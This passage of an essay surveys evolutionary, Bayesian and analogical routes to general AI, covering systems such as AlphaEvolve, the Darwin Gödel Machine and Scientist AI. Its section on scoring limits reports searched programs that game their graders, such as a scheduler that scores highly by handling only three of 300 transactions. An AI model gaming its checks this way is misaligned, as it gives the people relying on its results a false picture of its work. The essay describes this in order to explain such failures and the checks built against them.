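A language model that writes and runs code therefore supports both Marcus's view and Sutton's. To multiply two 20-digit numbers, it can write a one-line program, which the computer runs by exact rules to get the right answer. This supports Marcus, because the symbolic part is more reliable at this work than the network. But the model learned from data how to write the program and when to use it, as Sutton would predict. Sutton wouldn't accept language models as a clear win for his side, however. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they depend too heavily on human text and don't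 learn from their own experience.

The history of AI in mathematics also gives each side some support. AlphaGeometry relied on geometry rules that people had written, AlphaProof needed only a general checker, and the models of 2025 reached gold-medal level without a checker, a trend that favours Sutton. But many of the proofs of 2026 used Lean, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also drew on mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics written by people. Mathlib is a counterexample to the view that writing knowledge by hand is never worth the effort. It probably succeeded where Cyc failed because mathematical definitions are exact. Theorems in mathlib have no exceptions, so a proof can use thousands of them without becoming less certain, whereas each rule of thumb Cyc used made its conclusions less certain.

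## Evolutionary approaches and their barriers

An evolutionary program imitates natural selection. It makes altered copies of its current candidate solutions (variation), scores them, and keeps the best as parents for the next round (selection). Each copy keeps most of its parent's features (inheritance), so improvements can accumulate. Programmers have to supply a way to score the candidates, but they don't have to write down what the program should know. The method is called a genetic algorithm when the candidates are strings of symbols or numbers, and genetic programming when they are programs.

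Suppose we want a formula that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 6 and 12. A run might start with four random formulas:

| Formula | Answers | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x × x | 1, 4, 9 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| x + x | 2, 4, 6 | 0 + 2 + 6 = 8 |
| x + 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 3 + 1 + 7 = 11 |

The program discards the bottom two and makes changed copies of the others. A mutation alters one part at random. It might turn x × x into x × 3, which gives 3, 6 and 9, for an error of 4. A crossover puts part of one parent into another. Replacing the first x in x + x with x × x gives (x × x) + x, which is exactly right. Real runs use hundreds or thousands of programs over many generations, and most changes make a program worse.

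### Why small improvements must score

A program might search for a hidden target of 100 bits, each 0 or 1. It starts with a random string and repeatedly makes a copy in which each bit has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping. It keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the current string.

Suppose every correct bit earns a point. If k bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is about k/(100e), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for the next improvement is therefore about 100e/k trials, which is five or six trials when 50 bits are wrong and 272 when only one is. These waits add up to about 100e × ln 100, or 1,250 trials.

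If the target and the mutations stay the same but only the complete answer counts, a string with 99 correct bits scores no higher than one with 50. The program therefore searches at random among 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰. At a billion trials a second, it would need about 40 trillion years.

### What slows the search

Even a good score carries little information. Learning whether a copy is better or worse than its parent provides at most one bit. Backpropagation calculates which way to adjust every parameter in a neural network, using about three times the compute of a single prediction. To get the same information from scores alone, a program would have to nudge each parameter in turn, running a network with 70 billion parameters 70 billion times. Evolutionary programs usually test random changes to many parameters at once, which gives a much rougher guide. They are more useful where calculus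 doesn't apply, such as deciding whether a program should sort a list before searching it.

Each trial can also take a lot of computing. Scoring a string of bits takes almost no time, but scoring a design for a neural network may require training the network. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system that can spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At that rate, even the easy version of the 100-bit problem would take 125,000 hours of computing.

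Programs evolved over many generations tend to fill up with useless code, a problem known as bloat. Suppose any change to a working part ruins a program. A program with ten working parts and nothing else can't survive any change, but if it also has 90 idle parts, such as adding 5 − 5, it survives nine in ten random changes to a single part. Its descendants are then more likely to remain in the population, although the idle parts contribute nothing to the score. As idle code builds up, the programs run more slowly and most mutations have no effect. Researchers can deduct points for length, but a heavy penalty also removes code that a later version might have used.

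Runs of evolutionary algorithms eventually stop producing anything new, whereas natural evolution has kept producing new things for billions of years. Researchers call this capacity open-endedness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 definition under which an open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. The second condition rules out random noise, which is always new but has no pattern to learn.

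Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that closeness to an ambitious goal is a poor way to score candidates, because the steps that lead to the goal often don't resemble it. In the run above, x × 3 had a smaller error than x × x, so a program that kept only its best formula would have thrown away x × x, which it needed later. They propose novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In a 2011 experiment with simulated robots in a difficult maze, robots rewarded for ending up near the exit got stuck in dead ends and solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. Robots rewarded for reaching new places solved it in 39. But a maze has a limited number of places to go, while a program can differ from earlier programs in endless useless ways, so someone or something still has to judge which differences are interesting. Researchers have begun to use language models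 for this.

### The argument from natural evolution

Evolution has produced general intelligence at least once, so perhaps a computer search can do it too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two versions of this argument. According to the first, evolutionary algorithms will produce human-level intelligence once computers are fast enough. According to the second, if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard for engineers, whatever method they use.

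The version about evolutionary algorithms depends on how much computing evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution within one year would take a computer capable of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. Their figures for a single neuron imply a lower end nearer 10³⁴. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put evolution's total computation at about 10⁴¹ operations. That is 200 trillion times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4, and 500 billion times the largest training run Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

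A deliberate search could be far more efficient than natural selection, which selected heavily for traits such as resistance to parasites and kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought a deliberate search might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and found no good way to choose between them. Reducing Cotra's total by a factor of 10¹⁰ would still leave 50 times the compute of the projected 2030 training run, while a factor of 10²⁵ would leave an amount that a single graphics card could handle. That range is too wide to be useful for forecasting, and it doesn't limit other approaches. Neural networks have produced major proofs with a minute fraction of evolution's compute, though they had the advantage of learning from text written by people, who had already evolved.

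The version about engineers avoids this calculation but faces a different objection. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. Our own existence therefore can't show that intelligence is easy to evolve. Some philosophers disagree, because they hold that we should favour theories on which more observers like us exist. That principle makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, but it also leads to extreme conclusions in other cases, such as near-certainty that the universe contains infinitely many people like us.

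Other evidence is less exposed to this selection effect. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved memory and tool use separately from our ancestors. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. We could have existed without clever octopuses, so their existence suggests that a simple nervous system can evolve into a clever animal's without extraordinary luck. However, that ancestor already had a nervous system, and evolving one may have been the hard part. No other surviving lineage has reached human-level intelligence either.

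The timing of intelligence on Earth also supports the argument from evolution. If intelligence required several very unlikely steps in sequence, most planets where it evolved would reach it late in their habitable period. Earth took about 4.4 billion of roughly 5.5 billion habitable years. With n such steps, the chance of finishing that early on such a planet is (4.4/5.5)ⁿ, or 21% for seven steps and 1% for 20. This makes a long series of very unlikely steps improbable, but it can't rule out one or two extremely unlikely ones. The argument from evolution is therefore moderate evidence that engineers can find a route to AGI, and very weak evidence about when.

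### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes usually break a program. A language model can suggest changes that a programmer might make, so a much larger share of its changes are worth testing. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used millions of suggestions from small models. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, needs only thousands from more capable models.

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system picks a parent program from its database and gives it to a Gemini model, along with other good programs and their scores. The model writes an edit, and the system runs the edited program and stores it with its score.

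The best-known result concerns multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 for complex numbers, the first such improvement in 56 years. It evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than evolving the methods directly. The program's score depended on the fewest multiplications it achieved and on how many of its random starts achieved that number. An edit could therefore raise the score by making the program more dependable, long before any run broke the record. Giving a point for every correct bit provides the same advantage in the 100-bit problem.

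Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. At Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports more recent uses. One raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

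The Darwin Gödel Machine searches for a better coding agent. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so Zhang's team tested each change instead. An agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code. The new version then attempts up to 200 software repairs from SWE-bench. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20% to 50%. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed, so all the improvement came from its harness, which gained better editing tools and a step that makes several attempts and chooses the best.

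Stanley and Lehman's ideas influenced the design. The system keeps every version that can still edit code, and even a weak one has some chance of becoming a parent. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues made the system always build on its latest version, it did worse. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform.

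Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the model run more of the process in *AVO* (Agentic Variation Operators). A coding agent powered by Claude Opus 4.6 decided which earlier versions to study, what to change and when to test. It worked for seven days on graphics-chip code for attention, the central calculation in a transformer. Versions were scored on speed, with zero for any that gave wrong answers. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. The last was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, which experts had spent months optimising.

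In August 2026 their employer, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), reported that AVO had scored 100% on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 using Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's official score as about 30%. NVIDIA acknowledges that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the two tests used different settings. The public games are also easier. Another harness, VISTA, completed the same 183 levels with the same model in 7,542 actions, compared with AVO's 6,624. For the games, NVIDIA describes the same agent with its memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls, but no evolving population of candidates. The result is therefore good evidence for the value of a harness, but not for evolutionary search.

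### How much the evolution contributes

If a language model makes good suggestions, having it write many programs from scratch and keeping the best might work nearly as well as evolving them. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested this on five problems with three evolutionary methods in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. Researchers usually allow both approaches the same number of candidates, but an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so each candidate uses about six times as many tokens as a fresh one. With equal numbers of tokens, and with cheating programs removed, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons.

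In the other three, it won by 23% to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Small edits to a good solution kept improving it, and evolution depends on this. Most of the tests used one small model, GPT-5 mini, and they ended while evolution was still improving, so its advantage may be larger in longer runs.

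### Why the score remains the limit

Evolutionary search also favors programs that exploit mistakes in its scoring. One of the five problems was to schedule 300 database transactions efficiently. The top-scoring program got five times the baseline score by scheduling only three of them. In one run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick.

A rare flaw in a scorer can ruin a search. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives top marks to one candidate in 10,000. Someone who checks ten candidates will almost certainly miss the problem, but a search that tries 8,000 has a 55% chance of finding it. If it does, selection fills the population with copies of the wrongly scored candidate. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), only two of one method's 40 runs found the most extreme version of the scheduling trick, so a researcher who ran that method once would probably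 not have seen it.

Better checks help. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent reads the code of each successful candidate and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. But that agent can make mistakes, and the search may find cheats it misses. People also have to work out what they want to measure. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

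AlphaEvolve's designers restrict it to problems that a program can grade, which excludes anything that needs manual experiments. Evolution therefore has the same difficulty with hard-to-grade work as reinforcement learning. To evolve AGI, researchers would need a score that rises with each small step towards general intelligence, is practical to calculate thousands of times, and can't be raised by cheating. The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most tests to measuring useful general work, but a model that completes none of its projects scores zero no matter how close it came, as in the hard version of the 100-bit problem.

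## Bayesian approaches and their barriers

An evolutionary search needs a score that rises with each small improvement. A Bayesian learner needs a list of hypotheses and a probability for each one before any evidence comes in. Bayes' rule then determines how the evidence changes those probabilities:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis h before the learner sees the data d. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing those data if h is true. P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, and P(h | d) is the posterior, the updated probability of h.

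Suppose a travel agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a new customer cares mainly about price and a 70% chance that she cares mainly about time. Customers of the first kind choose a cheap, slow flight over a fast, expensive one 90% of the time, and the others do so 20% of the time. If the customer picks the cheap flight, the probability that she cares mainly about price rises to (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 66%. If she makes the same choice again, it rises to 90%.

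### An ideal that no computer can run

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. Its prior probability for a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and l(p) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations start with an advantage. To predict the next symbol, the learner compares the value of M for each possible continuation.

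Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates the preference for simplicity with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rules 2k and 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 both fit these four numbers, but the first gives 10 as the next number and the second gives 58. Solomonoff's learner would strongly favour 10, because the first rule takes a much shorter program.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) explains the limit on this learner's total loss. If the true rule starts with a weight of one in a million, the learner will lose at most about 20 bits more in total than someone who knew the rule from the start, however long the sequence.

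Hutter's AIXI extends the idea from prediction to action. At each step, it considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with events so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. Υ is the agent's intelligence. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. AIXI has the highest possible score.

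No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. To be sure of K, a computer would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those may still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will stop. A computer can therefore improve its estimate forever without knowing how close it is. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the measure into a practical test. Limiting each program's running time would remove the problem in principle, but there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, which is too many to run them all.

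This limit rules out running AIXI itself, even in principle, but it doesn't rule out AGI, since people have general intelligence and can't run AIXI either. Whether Bayesian methods could lead to AGI depends on how well approximations that need less computation work.

### Why inference stays hard

A practical program uses a limited set of variables, but even 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient have 2³⁰ possible combinations. A table giving the probability of every combination needs 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, about 1.07 billion, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which record only the direct dependencies between variables. If no variable depends directly on more than three others, each needs at most 2³ = 8 probabilities, so the whole network needs at most 240.

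Calculating probabilities in a small network can still be extremely slow. Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof of this encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle is to choose which statements are true so that every condition, such as "A or B or not C", holds. In the network, coin flips decide which statements are true, further variables record which conditions hold, and a final variable records whether they all do. The probability that they all hold is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could always calculate such probabilities quickly could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

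Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, once the network includes some observations, it is just as hard to guarantee an approximate answer within any fixed margin below 0.5. Someone who always answers "50%" is never off by more than 0.5, so in the worst case no fast method can guarantee anything much better. But this result applies only to worst cases. Exact inference is fast, for example, if each variable depends directly on at most one other, and many useful networks are nearly that simple.

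Programs that can't calculate exact answers usually rely on one of two approximations. The first, sampling, simulates many random cases and counts the results. For a probability near 50%, the typical error is 5 percentage points with 100 samples and half a percentage point with 10,000, so each extra digit of precision takes 100 times as many samples. If the observations had only a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, simple sampling discards nearly every case because it doesn't match them. Better methods start from one explanation of the observations and change it a little at a time, but they may never reach an equally good explanation that is very different.

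Variational approximation replaces the true posterior with the closest match from a simpler family, often one that treats the variables as independent. Suppose a lamp has failed because either the bulb or the fuse is broken, with equal probability, and almost certainly not both. If the approximation gave each an independent 50% chance of being broken, it would put a 25% chance on both being broken and 25% on neither. The usual method avoids these nearly impossible combinations by putting almost all the probability on one explanation, say the bulb, and very little on the fuse. The result is faster to compute than the true posterior but far too confident that the bulb is to blame.

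### Hypotheses the learner never had

Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Suppose a learner assumes that coin tosses are independent and estimates only the chance of heads. If heads and tails alternate for 1,000 tosses, it becomes 95% sure that the chance of heads is between 47% and 53%, but it still predicts the next toss no better than a guess. More data only make it more confident in its estimate, because none of its hypotheses makes a toss depend on the one before.

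Solomonoff's learner avoids this by including every program, which is also why no computer can run it. Designers of practical systems have to balance a broad set of hypotheses against fast inference, and Bayes' rule gives them no way to invent a hypothesis they left out.

Bayesian approaches also require choosing a prior. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Even someone who accepts the principle must decide what counts as simple, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters with enough data, but it can matter a great deal after one or two examples, when a learner most needs a good prior.

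### Learning a character from one example

The best case for the Bayesian approach is a 2015 program that learns a handwritten character from a single picture. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum describe it in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. The program represents a character as a set of instructions for moving a pen. It learned its prior from pictures and recordings of people's pen strokes in 30 alphabets. The prior covers how many strokes a character is likely to have, which shapes are common and how strokes tend to join.

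When the program is given a new character, it works out several sets of pen strokes that could have drawn it. It then adjusts these strokes to fit another picture and calculates how probable that picture would be if it showed the same character. In the main test, people and programs were given one character and had to find another example of it among 20 choices.

| Test-taker | Errors |
|---|---|
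| Bayesian program | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed for learning from one example | 8.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |

When both systems had only five alphabets to learn from, the Bayesian program's error rate was still 4.0% to 4.3%, while the standard network's rose above 22%. The program could also draw new examples of a character, and judges trying to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

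It learned so much from one picture because its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes. Nobody knows a similar rule for how contracts or business plans are put together. Tenenbaum, one of the designers, acknowledges in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that in every area where such models predict human reasoning well, scientists wrote at least part of the model by hand. Cyc faced a similar barrier, although the Bayesian program needed far less handwritten knowledge and could learn the details.

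Tenenbaum's group now has language models write the Bayesian models. In one prototype, a language model reads about a series of canoe races and writes a small program with variables for each athlete's strength and effort. A standard inference method then estimates how strong each athlete is. If the description mentions that someone barely slept, the language model adds a variable for that. Each program contains only what is relevant to the problem, which keeps inference fast, and the language model supplies hypotheses that no designer listed in advance.

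The prototype's answers were closer to people's judgements than those of a language model alone. But the test covered only sports contests, and answers that resemble human judgement can still be wrong. If the language model leaves out a relevant cause, the inference that follows can't add it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question and argues that data from one level can't answer questions at a higher level unless we add causal assumptions. The first level concerns association, such as whether patients who take a drug recover more often. The second concerns intervention, such as whether giving patients the drug would make them recover more often. The third concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

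Suppose half of all patients have a severe illness, and doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. These are the recovery rates:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Without the drug | 80% | 30% | 70% |

Patients who take the drug recover less often overall, but only because most of them were sicker to begin with. To find the effect of giving it to everyone, Pearl's back-door formula weights each group by its share of all patients:

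P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) × P(y | x, z)

Here y is recovery, x is taking the drug, z is the severity of the illness, and "do" means that someone imposes the treatment rather than observing it. The probability of recovery is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% with the drug and 55% without it, so the drug helps.

The same table could describe a harmful drug. If doctors had recorded severity after treatment, and the drug had made mild cases severe, the right comparison would be 58% with 70%. A reader can't tell from the table alone which account is true.

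Even a perfect experiment can't fully answer questions at the third level. If 70% of patients recover with the drug and 55% without it, the chance that the drug caused a treated patient's recovery could be anywhere from 21% to 64%. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that information from lower levels almost never fully determines the answers at higher ones.

The mathematics is sound, but the limit applies to systems that can only observe. A system that gives the drug to patients at random collects data from the second level directly. AI agents already do something similar when they change a line of code to see what breaks, or press a key in an ARC game to learn what it does. The British research funder ARIA (2026) describes an AI scientist called Albert in which one agent explores a simulated laboratory, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third chooses which hypothesis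 to test next.

Language models can also read about other people's experiments. Although the models are trained to predict text, a report of a drug trial contains the result of an intervention, and textbooks supply the causal assumptions that Pearl says a learner needs. In *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), seven leading models almost always gave answers consistent with the back-door formula. But the questions supplied a table of counts, so they tested whether models could use a known causal structure, not whether they could discover one.

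Models trained on records of what people did face a related problem. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics after a test that the record doesn't mention. A model that learns from such records may prescribe antibiotics itself and then treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient has an infection. Genewein and colleagues call these errors causal delusions and argue that models must learn from the results of their own actions to avoid them. In early 2026, they considered models unreliable at interactive tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 that September suggests that this was not a lasting barrier, at least in games.

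### Bayesian inference inside neural networks

Ordinary training can lead a neural network to behave like a Bayesian learner. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a network trained on tosses of many coins, each with a different bias. The network doesn't receive the coin's bias as input, so it achieves the lowest average loss by weighing the possible biases according to the tosses so far. If every bias is equally common and seven of the first ten tosses are heads, the best prediction is an 8/12, or 67%, chance of heads on the next toss. Small networks trained this way match the exact Bayesian answer with their parameters fixed during the test.

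In-context learning, or learning from examples in a prompt, may work similarly, with kinds of text in place of coins. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this account from toy problems to large language models. The network does much of the computationally demanding inference once, during training, and can then answer quickly.

Language models match Bayesian prediction only imperfectly. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of the subject, notes that the order of the examples in a prompt affects the models' predictions, even where it should make no difference. In another experiment, transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols closely matched the exact Bayesian method at that length but failed badly at 1,024. Missing hypotheses are also still a problem. Genewein and colleagues explain that if a task has zero probability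 under the training data, the theory doesn't guarantee that any prompt can teach it. For a model trained on much of the internet, nobody can say exactly which tasks those are.

Developers can also teach models Bayesian updating directly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated customer and then see which one the customer chose. After five rounds, the models recommended flights from new sets.

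| Recommender | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B without extra training | 37% |
| Gemma trained on the customers' real choices | 61% |
| Gemma trained on a Bayesian program's guesses | 76% |
| The Bayesian program | 81% |

The guesses made better training data than the right answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. A likely reason is that each guess followed from the evidence available at the time, while the right answer also depended on preferences the customer hadn't yet revealed. The skill carried over to hotels and online shopping, where writing an exact Bayesian program would be much harder.

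Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on real choices. Its middle layers contained estimates of the customer's preferences. Altering those estimates changed its recommendations, so it had learned more than surface imitation, though the effect was smaller than it would be in a fully Bayesian system. The result shows that networks can learn the method, but these are small, older models and the task has only 624 possible customers, so it is unclear how far the method extends.

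### Scientist AI

The most ambitious attempt to combine the two approaches is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, is developing at the non-profit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design. A neural network called the Predictor would estimate the Bayesian probability that any statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it would try to explain what people write instead of imitating it. For harder questions, a second network would propose possible explanations, and the Predictor would judge each one and average the results.

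The main aim is safety. Training would never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, which should make it unlikely to develop goals of its own. The design is also relevant to the barriers to Bayesian AI because its hypotheses can be anything a sentence can express, a far broader range than pen strokes. However, the system would still consider only the explanations that the second network proposed.

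Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that exact inference is usually intractable, and their accuracy claims hold only as data and computing grow without limit. They specify what the step that labels claims and facts must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

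Scientist AI's training would penalise inconsistent probabilities, and Potash tested whether ordinary models are already consistent. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a source being careful, and a report from it has a 90% probability of being true if the source is careful and 60% if it isn't. The model's probability for the report should then be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. Potash asked models for each of these numbers separately. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Weaker models did much worse on claims with several connected parts and only verbal evidence, such as "most sources are careful". Gemini 3.8 Flash's average gap on those claims was equivalent to the difference between 50% and 65%.

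A consistent model can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was equivalent to answering 58% when the correct probability was 50%, though some questions gave only rough verbal descriptions that no reader could convert into exact numbers. Within every model, larger inconsistencies tended to accompany larger errors, so developers could use inconsistency to find unreliable answers even when nobody knows the correct answer.

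## Analogical approaches and their barriers

An analogical system deals with a new case by comparing it with a familiar one. Researchers use "analogy" for two methods. One judges a case by how similar cases turned out, as a bank does when it compares a loan applicant with past borrowers. The other applies a pattern of relations from one situation to another that may look nothing like it, as when a teacher compares electric current to water in a pipe.

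### Judging by similar cases

The nearest-neighbour method stores past cases and gives a new case the same answer as the closest one. Suppose a bank compares borrowers by age and income. If the past borrower most like a new applicant repaid the loan, the method predicts that the applicant will repay too.

A kernel machine takes many stored cases into account. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gives the general formula:

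y = g( Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b )

x is the new case, each xᵢ is a stored case, and the kernel K measures how similar they are. Training sets the weights aᵢ and the constant b, and g turns the total into an answer. Suppose aᵢ is +1 for borrowers who repaid and −1 for those who didn't, b is zero, and K is 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between two people. The nearest borrower, at a distance of 1, repaid and contributes 0.5. Three others, at a distance of 2, defaulted and contribute −0.2 each. The total is −0.1, so the kernel machine predicts a default, whereas the nearest-neighbour method predicted repayment.

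Someone must also choose how to measure similarity. A bank might compare an applicant aged 30 who earns £40,000 with two past borrowers, one aged 31 on £43,000 and one aged 60 on £41,000. With income in thousands of pounds, the distances are about 3 and 30, so the 31-year-old is closer. With income in pounds, they are about 3,000 and 1,000, so the 60-year-old is closer. A good measure would reflect how much each difference matters to repayment, which is part of what the bank wanted to learn.

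### Why similarity fails in many dimensions

Recording more attributes of each case can make matters worse. Each attribute adds a dimension, so ten attributes place the borrowers in a ten-dimensional cube. If the borrowers are spread evenly, a smaller cube containing 10% of them must have sides 0.1^(1/n) times as long as the full cube's, where n is the number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Share of each side needed to cover 10% of the volume |
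|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 98% |

With 100 attributes, a neighbourhood of "similar" borrowers covers almost the whole range of ages and incomes. Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, until the nearest case is hardly nearer than any other. The distance between two random points typically differs from the average by nearly half in two dimensions, but by only about 2% in 1,000 dimensions.

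Real data are rarely so evenly spread. A photograph with a million pixels has a million dimensions, but pictures of one face vary mainly with the lighting, the angle and the expression. A program that measured those instead of individual pixels could still find similar pictures. The difficulty is finding the right description of the data, which kernel machines mostly leave to their designers. Kernel machines also scale badly, because standard training compares every pair of examples, so a million examples require a table of a trillion numbers.

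### Mapping one situation onto another

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that a good analogy matches relations between things and ignores most of their individual features. In her theory, called structure mapping, a relation is more likely to be matched if it belongs to a connected system, especially one of causes and effects.

An experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak shows how analogy can solve a problem. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also damage the healthy tissue in its path. Few people think of the intended solution unless they have first read a story about a general.

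| The general | The doctor |
|---|---|
| An army must capture a fortress | Rays must destroy a tumour |
| A whole army on one road would set off mines | One strong ray would damage healthy tissue |
| Small groups arrive by many roads at once | ? |

The mapping pairs the army with the rays, the fortress with the tumour, and the roads with paths through the body. Making the same substitutions in the last row gives the solution of aiming many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The analogy works even though armies and rays have almost no features in common.

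In the 1980s, Gentner and her colleagues wrote a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, that finds such mappings between descriptions written in logic. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that people had already done the hard part by writing the descriptions. For the general's story, someone has to record that many roads lead to the fortress and leave out the weather and the general's medals. Matching two descriptions is much easier once they contain little besides the relevant relations.

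Hofstadter and his student Melanie Mitchell had designed Copycat to build its own descriptions, though only of strings of letters. In one problem, abc changes to abd, and Copycat has to change xyz in the same way. The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing follows z. Copycat runs many small pieces of code that detect features partly at random and build competing descriptions. Sometimes it detects that a begins the alphabet and z ends it. It then reverses the rule, replacing the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet, and answers wyz.

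Copycat found the relevant relations itself, but only from a short list of concepts that its designers had written, such as "successor", "first" and "opposite". A program that could compare armies with rays would need far more concepts, and writing them all by hand would run into the same problem as Cyc.

### Language models and altered alphabets

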